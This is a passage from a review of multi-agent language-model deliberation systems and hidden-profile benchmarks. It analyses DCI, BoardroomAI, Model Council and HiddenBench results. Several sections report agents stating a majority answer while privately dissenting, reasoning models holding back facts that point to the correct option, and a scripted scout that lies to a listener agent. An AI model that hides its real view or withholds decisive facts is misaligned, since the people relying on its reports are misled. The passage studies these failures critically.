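6. **Convergence test.** The session ends if the test succeeds. Otherwise it returns to the challenge stage or, after the second round, moves to a forced decision.

The total score of option $o$ is

$$\text{Total}(o) = \sum_{c} w_c \sum_{d} s_{d,o,c}\; q_d\; e_d\; f_d.$$

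Here $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$, and $s_{d,o,c}$ is the score agent $d$ gives option $o$ on that criterion. The other three factors are the agent's stated confidence $q_d$, the strength of its evidence $e_d$, and its relevance to the criterion $f_d$.

The test succeeds if the top option leads by a set margin, if it has majority support, or if no remaining objection is fatal. A session can therefore converge without agreement. Suppose there is one criterion, and scores are weighted only by each agent's confidence. Three agents with 50% confidence give option A an 8 and option B a 7. The Challenger, with 90% confidence, gives A a 3 and B an 8. A's total is 3 × 8 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.9 = 14.7, and B's is 3 × 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.9 = 17.7. B wins by 20%, which is above the margin of 0.15, although three of the four agents prefer A. Stated confidence is a risky weight, because language models are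 often overconfident in wrong answers.

### When the agents don't converge

The forced decision goes through up to four methods, moving to the next only if the current one doesn't produce a single winner. Suppose a company must choose between a small, a medium and a large computer system without knowing whether demand will grow. The table shows scores out of 10 for each choice.

| | Demand stays low | Demand grows |
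|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 1 |
| Medium | 6 | 5 |
| Large | 4 | 8 |

**Pairwise wins** compares the options two at a time and chooses the one that wins most often. Here every comparison is a tie because each option beats each of the others in exactly one scenario.

**Minimax regret** measures how far each option falls short of the best one in the same scenario. If demand grows, the small system scores 1 and the best option scores 8, so the small system's regret is 7.

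| | Regret if demand stays low | Regret if demand grows | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Large | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The medium system wins because its largest regret is the smallest.

If there is still a tie, **robust satisficing** comes next. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defines it as deciding what result would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. If a score of 5 is good enough, only the medium system qualifies in both scenarios, but if the threshold is 4, the medium and large systems tie.

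**Choice by the Integrator** settles any remaining tie. The Integrator picks one of the top two options.

A known weakness of minimax regret is that a losing option can determine the winner. If the company rules out the small system, the medium one becomes the best choice for low demand, and the large system's regret there drops from 6 to 2. The medium system's largest regret is now 3, so the large system wins, even though the discarded option was the worst of the three. Decision theorists call this a violation of Chernoff's condition. A problem set for the University of Washington's *Decision Theory* course illustrates it with a diner who prefers chocolate cake to lemon cake until the waiter says there is no ice cream.

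This matters for DCI because the compression stage keeps only three finalists. Discarding an option that is worse than some other option in every scenario is harmless, since it is never the best option against which regret is measured. But the limit can also remove an option that is best in one scenario, and this can change which finalist wins. It is also unclear what the scenarios would be in practice. DCI's agents score options on criteria such as cost, and Prakash doesn't explain how the system turns those scores into regrets.

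The descriptions of the forced decision don't match either. Prakash's main text lists all four methods, the pseudocode lists only pairwise wins and minimax regret, and the table of experimental settings lists only pairwise wins. This matters because only the Integrator's choice ensures a single winner. A much simpler rule would also ensure one. The framework in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) uses the first agent's solution if the group reaches no decision before the round cap.

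### The decision packet

DCI returns a "decision packet" with five parts:

- the selected option and the reasons for it
- objections that the group raised but didn't resolve
- the minority report, with the dissenters' reasoning and confidence
- next steps
- reopening conditions, meaning events that should lead someone to reconsider the decision

In the example, the group decides to let the system deliver some events more than once and discard the duplicates. The minority report states that the unalterable ledger "remains conceptually superior for auditability but impractical within constraints." The group would reopen the decision if the client insisted on true exactly-once delivery, if the required throughput rose tenfold, or if the team shrank or had less time.

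The reopening conditions are the most useful part of this example, because an engineer can check each one. The minority report is less convincing because it concedes the majority's argument that the rejected option is impractical. The shortened version that Prakash prints also doesn't identify who still favoured the ledger or how confident they were.

The pseudocode adds an overall confidence value calculated from the winning option, without using the record of objections. The experiments don't test whether this value matches how often decisions turn out well, so the packet's explicit uncertainty is mostly verbal.

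### What the termination proof leaves out

Prakash proves that every session ends after a limited number of rounds. A session runs for at most $R_{\max}$ rounds, and the forced decision then selects a winner if the agents haven't converged. Agents can also open a side session on part of the problem, so the proof limits how deeply sessions can be nested. If there are at most $B_d$ sessions at depth $d$, the total number of rounds is at most

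$$T_{\max} = R_{\max}\sum_{d=0}^{D_{\max}} B_d.$$

Suppose each session has two rounds, the main session opens three side sessions, and each of those opens three more. The limit is then 2 × (1 + 3 + 9) = 26 rounds. DCI also limits a session and everything nested inside it to 50 rounds in total.

The proof counts rounds, so it assumes that every round ends, which requires every model call to return and every agent to produce valid output eventually. Prakash doesn't state a limit on how many times the system may re-prompt an agent after invalid output. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of producing valid output on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row in only about one of every 1,000 contributions. But if something in the prompt always caused invalid output, the round would never end.

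Invalid output was a problem in the experiments. Prakash had to turn off the model's extended reasoning because it caused parsing failures. *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026) reports a more severe case in debates where most agents supported an unsafe policy. After three rounds, the program could not parse 76% of the final arbiter's responses and counted them as not adopting the policy, so the adoption rate appeared to fall from 90% to 23%.

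A designer could close the gap with a timeout on every call and a limit on attempts. In DCI's challenge stage, four agents comment on up to five options. If each comment takes one call and the system allows three attempts per call, the stage makes at most 60 calls. An agent that still fails could count as abstaining, but the packet should report this, since its missing contribution may have been the dissent. The Integrator's final choice is also a model call, so it needs a default in case the call fails.

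All 45 sessions in the main experiment ended with a packet. Prakash treats this as practical confirmation of the theorem, but zero failures in 45 sessions is compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

### A single agent scored higher

Prakash compared DCI with other ways of using the same model, including a single agent, a free debate among four agents, and four separate answers from which a judge model picked the best. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored every output from 1 to 10 without being told which system had produced it. The rubric covered completeness, reasoning, risks, trade-offs and how easily someone could act on the answer.

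| | DCI | Single agent | Free debate | Best of four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 tasks | 8.24 | 8.84 | 7.75 | 8.78 |
| Hidden-profile (5) | 9.56 | 9.25 | 9.03 | 9.30 |
| Late evidence (5) | 9.24 | 9.60 | 8.45 | 9.26 |
| Risk analysis (5) | 8.48 | 8.85 | 7.83 | 8.03 |
| Disagreement (5) | 8.15 | 8.87 | 8.24 | 8.68 |
| Policy (10) | 8.55 | 8.82 | 8.03 | 8.26 |
| Software architecture (10) | 8.13 | 8.73 | 5.78 | 9.19 |
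| Routine (5) | 5.39 | 7.88 | 8.58 | 8.86 |
| Tokens per task | 238,000 | 3,800 | 9,500 | 32,000 |

The single agent scored 0.60 points higher than DCI, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 1.06, and DCI used about 62 times as many tokens. DCI did worst on routine tasks, where the agents invented tensions about questions with clear answers. In several low-scoring sessions, a badly formed output at an early stage spoiled the later stages.

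Prakash's main positive claim is that structure improves discussion among agents. Across all tasks, DCI led free debate by 0.49, which could be due to chance. On the non-routine tasks, it led by 0.95 (confidence interval 0.41 to 1.54), but about 60% of that lead comes from the ten software architecture tasks, where free debate did unusually badly. On the other 30, DCI led by about 0.49. The single agent still beat DCI on the non-routine tasks, 8.96 to 8.60.

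The hidden-profile tasks, which require combining facts from several perspectives, were the only category in which DCI beat the single agent. Prakash reports a difference of 0.31, with a confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.49. But there were only five tasks. Under the Wilcoxon test, which Prakash names as the significance test, even five wins out of five would give a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The single agent also received the full problem, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when important facts are hidden from it. And the rubric rates the quality of the written answer, not whether the group found the right option.

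On the disagreement tasks, DCI scored 0.72 points below the single agent and slightly below free debate, even though a list of tensions and a minority report should be most useful there.

To check the judge, Prakash had three models score 20 of the outputs, four from each system. All three ranked the single agent above DCI and DCI above free debate. DCI's lead over free debate ranged from 0.21 points in GPT-4o's scores to 1.60 in Gemini's.

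### Half the sessions ended by force

About 51% of the 45 sessions ended in a forced decision, and the average session lasted 1.5 rounds. A forced decision comes only after both rounds, so at most one session can have converged in round two, and the other sessions that converged did so in round one. A second round of challenges therefore almost never removed the need for a forced decision, though it may have changed which option won. Prakash doesn't report whether forced decisions scored lower than the others.

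Prakash also removed parts of DCI to see which mattered. The version without roles scored 8.61, the one without labelled contributions 8.32, and the one without the convergence algorithm 8.33. All three scored higher than the full system's 8.24, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The differences are also hard to interpret because the reduced versions ran on 25 tasks, while the full system's average covers all 45. If the 25 tasks included fewer routine ones, they were easier overall. The full system scored 8.60 on non-routine tasks, almost the same as the version without roles.

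Using different models may help more than assigning different roles. A group of two Gemini and two GPT-4o agents scored 8.71 on five architecture tasks, while four Gemini agents scored 8.13 on ten. The test was small, though, and the single Gemini agent scored 8.73 on the ten tasks.

### Does the minority report preserve dissent?

Prakash lists preserved dissent among DCI's guarantees, and 98% of DCI's outputs contained a minority report, compared with none of the other systems' outputs. But those systems weren't designed to produce one, and a single agent has no minority to report on. It would be fairer to ask a single agent for the same packet, including the strongest case against its own choice.

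The single agent already did much of this without being asked. It listed an average of 10.5 risks and 7.3 objections per task, while DCI listed 4.3 and 3.8. A longer list may contain trivial or repeated points, but the judge also gave the single agent a higher score for identifying risks, 9.42 against 8.84.

The 98% figure measures how often the system filled in the section, not whether it recorded what the dissenters thought. At most one of the 45 outputs lacked a minority report, so at least four of the five routine tasks had one, even though their answers were supposed to be clear. Some of these reports probably describe disagreements that the format encouraged.

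Real dissent can also disappear before the system writes the report. An agent may never express it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked agents for a private answer as well as the one they gave the group, and found that agents sometimes stated the majority's answer while giving a different one in private. They model the effect with three rates:

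- $c$ is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- $a$ is how often such an agent then adopts that answer in private too.
- $\gamma$ is the net rate at which visible dissent moves agents towards the correct answer.

When only a few agents are right, open dissent adds to their number in proportion to $(1-c)\gamma$, while withheld dissent reduces it in proportion to $ca$. The correct minority therefore grows only if

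$$c < \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, the limit is about 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement more often than that, the correct minority shrinks. In the experiments, agents hid their disagreement less often when told to answer honestly and more often when told to value cohesion.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) found that agents that gave in to a scripted majority still internally represented the premise of their original answer while stating the majority's answer. This doesn't show that they still believed it. In free debate, only Llama agents gave in often enough to measure the effect.

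DCI's private proposals are a good safeguard at the start because they record each agent's view before the others can influence it. DCI has no similar check at the end. Prakash warns that even the Challenger may soften its objections from round to round. A final private question to each agent could show whether its view had really changed.

Information can also drop out during the discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave each agent some of the facts about a contested issue and tracked which facts appeared in later responses. After three rounds on news topics, in which every agent read all the others' responses, GPT-4.1 agents omitted about 68% of the critical facts. Gemini 3 agents omitted 35% and Qwen 3.5 agents 28%. These figures cover only what the agents wrote in the last round, so a system that keeps earlier contributions could still recover the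 missing facts.

DCI's shared document is meant to keep them, but Prakash didn't complete the planned test without the document, so its effect is unknown. The pseudocode also starts a new list of objections in each round and builds the minority report from the finalists and the latest list. That material would leave out any objection from round one that nobody repeats in round two, and it might leave out options that the agents dropped before the final three. The working system may handle this differently, but it is worth checking because about half of the sessions went to a second round.

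The last risk is that the written report misrepresents the minority's views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarize 1,000 people's opinions on each of several public questions. Every model represented the views of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than those of everyone else. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) found that summaries were more reliable when a separate step organized the conflicting opinions before the model wrote the summary, though some strong models did reasonably well without it. DCI's labelled contributions and separate minority section are consistent with these findings. Copying the dissenter's own words into the report would be safer still.

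A direct test would give one agent an important fact, let the other agents outvote it, and check whether the fact and the agent's reasoning appear in the minority report. Prakash's experiments measure only whether a minority report is present.

### Accountability and unearned confidence

Prakash doesn't recommend DCI for routine work, but argues that some decisions, such as policy choices with competing stakeholders, need a record that others can examine later. Prakash compares the minority report to a dissenting court opinion, which doesn't decide the case but may influence later ones. On this view, a somewhat lower quality score can be acceptable if the record shows what the group considered and what would justify reopening the decision.

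*Minority Sentinel* found that the lone dissenter is right in about a quarter of two-to-one splits, which is a good reason to keep minority positions. But recognizing these cases takes skill. The paper's trained classifier was right in 39 of the 48 cases where it overturned the majority, while a language model acting as judge lowered overall accuracy by 1.37 percentage points. Prakash didn't test whether a person reading DCI's report would do better or worse. Someone also has to watch for the reopening conditions, since DCI stops once it has returned the packet.

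According to Prakash, the most dangerous failure occurs when a group lacks the necessary knowledge and reaches a wrong decision through an orderly process. The process may then give the decision more credibility than it deserves. Other research suggests this concern is justified. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) examined 1,980 discussions among groups of five agents on topics from citizens' assemblies. The groups matched human scores for process quality, but their reasoning improved only slightly, mostly on the more tractable questions. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well as the others on every measure of discussion quality except concern for the common good.

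A long packet with objections, next steps and a minority report could mislead readers in the same way. The risk is greatest after a forced decision, because the agents didn't converge on the option at the top of the packet. DCI flags the decision as forced, but Prakash concedes that readers may overlook the flag. The pseudocode puts it in the packet's last field, and it would be harder to miss beside the decision.

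## BoardroomAI and Model Council: leaving disagreement open for a person

A system that must always name an option can make a divided group seem to agree more than it does. *BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) proposes a system that withholds its recommendation while certain matters remain unresolved. Model Council, from the AI search company Perplexity, answers immediately but marks where its models differ.

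### A graph of reasons

BoardroomAI is a prototype for making company decisions. A manager can step in at any point, for example to cut a budget or challenge an assumption. Specialist agents for areas such as finance, marketing and law add short statements to a shared graph, each with a type such as evidence, assumption, constraint, claim, objection or decision. Links record when one claim requires, supports or rebuts another, or when an objection undercuts a claim by attacking the reasoning behind it. Evidence needs a traceable source, so a claim doesn't become evidence just because several agents repeat it.

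In Manivannan's example, the agents agree on a staged product launch with a budget of 100 million, and the manager then cuts the budget to 40 million. A system that keeps only a transcript has to start again or risk keeping conclusions that depend on the old budget. BoardroomAI follows the links from the budget to find those conclusions.

A conclusion $v$ can have several independent justifications, each of which is a set of premises $J$. It keeps its support as long as one of them works:

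$$\text{supported}(v) = \bigvee_{J}\Big(\bigwedge_{\ell \in J} \text{active}(\ell)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{undercut}(J)\Big)$$

The large $\bigvee$ means "at least one" and the large $\bigwedge$ means "all". A justification works if all its premises $\ell$ are still active and no objection undercuts it.

Suppose the claim that a spring launch is feasible has two justifications, an advertising campaign that costs 90 million and a regional partnership that costs 30 million. After the cut, only the partnership still works, so the system marks the claim as *weakened*. A sales forecast that depends on the campaign alone becomes *stale*. If another claim contradicts the forecast, the forecast becomes *contested* instead, however many agents support it.

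The system passes on a change only if it alters a statement's content, status, working justifications or active objections. Legal conclusions that don't depend on the budget therefore stay as they are, and only the specialists whose work needs repair return to the discussion.

### Conflicts and probabilities

MACI measures disagreement as the distance between the agents' stated probabilities. BoardroomAI treats it as a conflict between statements and uses probabilities only for claims that someone can check. Each forecast must specify the event, the time period and how the system obtained the number.

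If finance gives a 60% chance of selling a million units within a year and marketing gives 70%, the system can average the two forecasts and keep both on record. It can't average them if marketing's figure is for two years, because the forecasts then cover different periods. Averaging also can't settle whether the company should share customer data to increase sales, since two agents may agree on every probability and still disagree about that.

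The distinction is less clear when forecasts for the same event are far apart, such as 20% and 90%. BoardroomAI keeps the individual numbers, but Manivannan doesn't specify how large a gap counts as a conflict that someone must resolve.

Uncertainty can still lead to a question for the manager. The system first removes options that break a hard constraint, then scores each remaining option $d$:

$$\text{Score}(d) = \sum_{i} w_i\, s_{i,d} - \sum_{j} P_{j,d}\, C_{j,d}\, v_j$$

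The first sum adds the option's scores $s_{i,d}$ on each criterion $i$, using weights $w_i$ that the manager has approved. The second subtracts, for each risk $j$, the product of its probability $P_{j,d}$, its loss $C_{j,d}$ and a severity weight $v_j$, and neither sum includes agents' votes.

Suppose the partnership scores 0.74 before risks and has one risk, with a loss of 0.5 and a severity weight of 1. If the agents can only narrow the risk's probability to between 10% and 30%, the partnership's total is between 0.59 and 0.69. A rival plan with no material risk scores 0.64, so the partnership scores higher only if the probability is below 20%. BoardroomAI is supposed to report this sensitivity and ask the manager to judge near ties like this one.

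### From objection to output

BoardroomAI may make a recommendation only when:

- the decision no longer relies on anything stale
- the options meet all hard constraints
- every objection has been answered, accepted as remaining, or explicitly deferred by a person
- the evidence and budget thresholds are met
- no required question to a person is still open

Suppose the legal agent objects that the regional partners would receive customers' purchase histories. The objection's status starts as "open" and can then change to one of four others.

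| Status | What happens in the example | Can the system recommend the partnership? |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has dealt with the objection | No |
| Answered | The contract turns out to require only anonymous sales totals | Yes |
| Accepted as remaining | The partners need the histories, and the plan goes ahead with that risk | Yes, with the objection in the minority report |
| Rejected with a basis | The objection refers to an outdated draft of the contract | Unclear |
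| Deferred by a person | The manager postpones the privacy question | Yes |

The fourth row is unclear because Manivannan lists rejection as a status but leaves it out of the stopping conditions, probably by oversight.

If the objection remains as an accepted risk, the output recommends the partnership and includes the legal agent's position, its evidence and what would change the recommendation, such as the partners asking for customers' names. The output also contains the alternatives, assumptions, sources, a log of the manager's changes and conditions for reopening the decision.

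Two details could weaken this protection. Only a person can defer a required value judgment, but Manivannan doesn't say who may accept an objection as remaining. If the agents can, they could allow a recommendation without answering the objection. The minority report also draws only on open and accepted objections, so a deferred one might appear only in the change log, where a later reader could miss it.

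When the conditions fail, the system abstains or returns an *unresolved decision packet*. Manivannan doesn't specify when the system should do each, or what the packet must contain. RAudit's informed refusal is more specific, since it must identify the missing evidence and a question whose answer would settle the matter.

### How budgets end the process

The stopping conditions alone don't guarantee that the deliberation ends. The skeptic agent looks for counterexamples and missing evidence, and a language model can nearly always produce another objection. The manager can also reopen finished work with every change.

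BoardroomAI tracks budgets for tokens, time and money. If the system refuses any call that would exceed the token budget, and every call uses some minimum number of tokens, the number of calls is limited. With 200,000 tokens and at least 500 per call, it can make at most 400 calls. Manivannan gives no termination proof, and this argument requires a strict cutoff that the published algorithm doesn't specify. A token budget also doesn't limit how long the system waits for the manager to answer a question, so that wait needs a deadline.

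Loops in the graph are a separate problem, because two claims that rebut each other could keep changing each other's status. BoardroomAI updates the claims in a loop together until their statuses settle. If they don't settle, it escalates the problem instead of picking a winner arbitrarily.

### Six abstentions in twelve cases

Manivannan tested parts of the design on artificial data, without human participants.

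| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The system finds every conclusion affected by a change | 600 generated graphs, no language models | Correct in all 600 when no links were missing |
| It still does so with 10% of the links missing | 240 generated cases | Correct in 60.4% |
| Agents can repair only the affected part and reach a new decision | 12 invented company cases | Valid decision in 6, abstention in 6 |
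| Objection statuses and minority reports preserve dissent | None | – |
| People understand what changed and rely on the output appropriately | None, but a study is planned | – |

The graphs had between 64 and 512 nodes. BoardroomAI inspected 14.6% of the nodes on average, while a simpler method that rechecks everything downstream of a change inspected 59.8%. The design guarantees a perfect score when the graph is complete, so the perfect score confirms that the program works as designed.

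The test with missing links is more informative, because in practice language models would have to identify the links. With 10% of the links missing, the system found an average of 90.6% of the affected conclusions. The rest would still look current, so a recommendation could pass the first stopping condition while relying on outdated support. BoardroomAI is supposed to restart the whole discussion if it detects an unreliable graph, but Manivannan switched that safeguard off for this test.

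In the 12 company cases, agents running GPT-5.6 Terra chose among four options, and then a change to the facts made a different option best. The selective method reran 62.1% of the statements and left every unaffected one alone. It called back only 11.1% fewer specialists.

A single agent, a full panel that started again and a structured panel that redid everything all reached a valid decision in every run, including on the six questions where BoardroomAI abstained. BoardroomAI abstained because the agent writing the decision hadn't received enough of the unchanged constraints and criteria. A manager who receives no recommendation therefore can't assume that the question is hard or that the agents disagree. The output would need to distinguish a disagreement about privacy, for example, from a decision agent that never saw the budget rule. Manivannan proposes adding the missing context to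 the repair packet but hasn't tested the fix.

### Three answers and a table

Perplexity launched Model Council on 5 February 2026 for subscribers to its Max plan. According to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*, the user picks three models, and each answers the question separately. A synthesizer then compiles a table showing where the answers agree, where they differ and which points appear in only one of them. The user can also open each full answer. The models available at launch included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0.

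The process ends after one pass because the models never respond to one another. This prevents them from changing their answers to match the others, but also from correcting one another's mistakes.

According to the technology outlet CIOL, Model Council's synthesizer resolves conflicts where it can and produces a single answer. It therefore determines which differences appear in that answer, and it could settle a conflict in favour of the wrong model. A user can check this by reading all three full answers, but doing so takes up much of the time the synthesis saves.

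Perplexity promises a "more accurate, higher-confidence answer" in its launch post, reproduced in LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026). Neither the post nor the coverage by Mint, CIOL and LeBigData cites a test of that promise or mentions a calibrated probability. A useful test would compare Model Council with its best single model and with a simple vote, and check how often the points the models agree on are wrong.

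Microsoft's research agent, Researcher, has a feature with the same name. According to Microsoft, it keeps the full reports by GPT and Claude and adds a summary of how they agree and differ. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports a 7-point benchmark gain for Critique, another Researcher feature, so the gain isn't evidence for the side-by-side comparison.

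### What people do with a split

Marking disagreement helps only if users respond to it sensibly. In *Why consensus is not verification*, Engelland praises Model Council for treating disagreement between models as a signal to slow down. Engelland also warns that models share errors, but ends the article by calling agreement among AI advisers a "green light". That advice is risky because models that share errors can agree on a wrong answer.

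*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to panels of AI advisers. The 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. The table covers panels of three and cases in which the participant initially disagreed with the panel's majority.

| | Switched to a correct majority, 3–0 | Switched to a correct majority, 2–1 | Resisted a wrong majority, 3–0 | Resisted a wrong majority, 2–1 |
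|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A visible dissenter made people more willing to keep their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants still became more accurate overall after seeing a 2–1 split. A 4–1 split among five advisers also helped, but a 3–2 split did not significantly improve accuracy and lowered confidence on two of the three tasks.

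People may also choose the side they already favour. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, had expert trivia teams answer questions and then see suggestions from two AI teammates. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up correct AI advice 64.5% of the time. When people and AI disagreed, the AIs' stated confidence was close to chance at identifying which side was right. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers.

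Agreement can mislead people more than disagreement does. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed the photos and the specifications separately and then gave a combined verdict. The verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. When people were shown that the assessments agreed, they overrode a wrong verdict 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they weren't shown this. Showing people a conflict barely changed how often they overrode a wrong verdict (46.2% against 46.7%).

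It was reasonable for participants to ignore conflict, since it didn't predict errors in that experiment, and they weren't told what a conflict meant. But the result suggests that the "agree" part of a table like Model Council's could do harm if users take it as proof.

### When an open answer is worth the wait

Returning a question unresolved makes the most sense when the answer depends on values and the person has authority that the agents lack. In the privacy example, more discussion might establish which data the partners need, but it can't determine how much privacy the company should give up for sales. If the agents had to reach a decision, a scoring rule would settle that tradeoff, and the manager might never notice having made the choice. Leaving a question open also makes sense when one obtainable fact, such as the wording of a contract, would settle it.

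The cost is delay, and the person may not choose any better. Suppose the group's leading option is right with probability $p_g$, the person would be right with probability $p_h$ after reading the packet, a wrong choice costs $L$ and the review costs $c$. Handing over the question pays off only if

$$(p_h - p_g)\,L > c.$$

If a mistake costs 100,000 and a day's review costs 10,000, review is worthwhile only if the person is more than 10 percentage points more likely to be right than the group. Waiting for a manager makes sense if it raises the probability of a correct decision from 70% to 85%, but not if it raises it only to 75%. For a value judgment there may be no $p_h$ to estimate, because the manager's decision partly determines what counts as the right choice.

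Leaving a question open can also decide it by default. If the partners' offer expires on Friday, an unresolved packet that nobody reads until Monday has the same effect as a rejection. A system could reduce this risk by giving each open question a deadline and a provisional option that applies if nobody answers. The manager would have to approve that option in advance, or the agents would again be making the value judgment.

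## Testing whether a group uses what its members know

Most experiments on these systems measure whether the answer was right, whether a prediction set included the right answer, or how often a unanimous group was wrong. These measures of the output don't show what the discussion contributed. If three agents all know the answer beforehand, they will get it right whether or not they listen to one another. In the example of the two treatments, a group that ignores the agent that noticed the allergy and confidently settles on A is still scored as correct if A happens to suit the patient.

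Hidden-profile tasks separate these cases. The facts that every member knows favour a wrong option, and facts that only single members know reveal the right one. A group can therefore succeed reliably only by pooling what its members know. Social psychologists introduced the design in the 1980s to study human groups. (Prakash's five tasks of this kind scored only the written answers.)

### An evacuation with four private facts

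*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one of them, four agents must decide whether to evacuate a village to West City, East Town or North Hill.

| Fact | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| A bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies | Everyone |
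| A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers | Everyone |
| A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where the school is usable but lacks privacy | Everyone |
| A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill | Everyone |
| The river is just below the bridge | Agent 1 |
| A dam upstream is about to release water | Agent 2 |
| A supply truck was heading to the tunnel | Agent 3 |
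| A massive fire blocks the supply truck | Agent 4 |

The driveway to North Hill is the only way out, because water from the dam will flood the bridge and the fire has cut off the tunnel. But the shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice.

Ruling out each wrong option takes two private facts. Agent 3 has little reason to mention a truck until agent 4 mentions the fire, and agent 4 doesn't know where the truck was going. An agent that shares only what it already considers important could easily leave out its fact.

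Li and colleagues designed three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept 57 of these, which GPT-4.1 answered correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one agent's share.

They then tested 15 models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time on average. In groups, only 30.1% of the agents' final choices were correct, which is no better than guessing, since most tasks have three options. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups did best at 67.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.0% and Flash-Lite 39.4%. Discussion didn't help GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower in groups than as a single agent with all the facts, so a model's single-agent score was a poor guide to how well its groups would do.

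People struggle with these tasks too. The table includes 24 groups of four people, who chatted for 15 minutes.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

### Failing to share or failing to weigh

A group could fail because its agents never mention the private facts or because they ignore those facts once mentioned. Li and colleagues tested which was happening by changing the procedure for GPT-4.1 on three tasks.

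| Change | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| A secretary agent summarizes the known facts each round | 10.0% |
| The prompt tells agents to share all their information | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents has instructions to dissent | 49.2% |
| Every agent must reveal all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

They conclude that the agents fail to bring out the facts but can weigh them well enough. The forced disclosure result strongly supports this, although it comes from one model and three tasks. The groups did much better than a single GPT-4.1 agent with all the facts (73.3%), so discussion probably helped once the facts were out. The secretary didn't help because it could only summarize what agents had already said.

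More rounds don't solve the problem either. Accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20, while a single agent with all the facts reached 73.3%. A better stopping rule is therefore unlikely to make up for members not sharing the decisive facts.

*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The majority was right in only 24.6% of its HiddenBench discussions, although the model scored 89.7% when it had every fact. The agents stated just 1.7% of their private facts in full, but this count relies on matching text, so it misses paraphrases. A separate copy of the model that read the whole transcript scored 25.6%, less than the 35.9% it scored with no notes. The transcript probably lowered the score by repeating the misleading shared facts.

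Asking agents for missing facts helps a great deal. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that decides after each message what the group needs next. For example, if the discussion is repeating itself, the controller asks the agent that has spoken least for one relevant fact that nobody has mentioned. Across 12 models, average accuracy on HiddenBench was 83% with the best controller and 26% when agents simply took turns. Agents given all the facts averaged 70% without discussion.

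The comparison is inexact. The two conditions probably didn't cover the same runs, since the controlled scores are all multiples of 1/45 and the others are multiples of 1/195, but this can't explain such a large gap. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it tries out the possible requests and measures how the agents react before choosing one.

Groups can also fail to use the evidence they share. Mansuri and colleagues split accuracy on their own hidden-profile task into two rates: how often the agents share enough evidence to settle the question, and how often the group then answers correctly. If the rates were 50% and 60%, the group would be right about 30% of the time. GPT-4o-mini shared enough evidence more often than reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but was less likely to answer correctly once it had. The reasoning models tended to disclose facts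 that supported their own answer and hold back facts that pointed to the correct one.

### Trusting a lone source

After an agent shares a private fact, the others still have to believe it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments that show why this is difficult.

The first was a hidden-profile test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. In 400 runs per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Anthropic suggests that agents either never share their private facts or don't press them once a consensus has formed, but doesn't report how often each happens.

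In the second experiment, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. The listener received no warning that a scout might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

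Making agents more trusting or more sceptical across the board would improve one result and worsen the other.

| | Lying scout | Hidden profile |
|---|---|---|
| Believes every report | Acts on the lie | Uses the decisive fact |
| Believes only what a second source confirms | Rejects the lie | Ignores the decisive fact |

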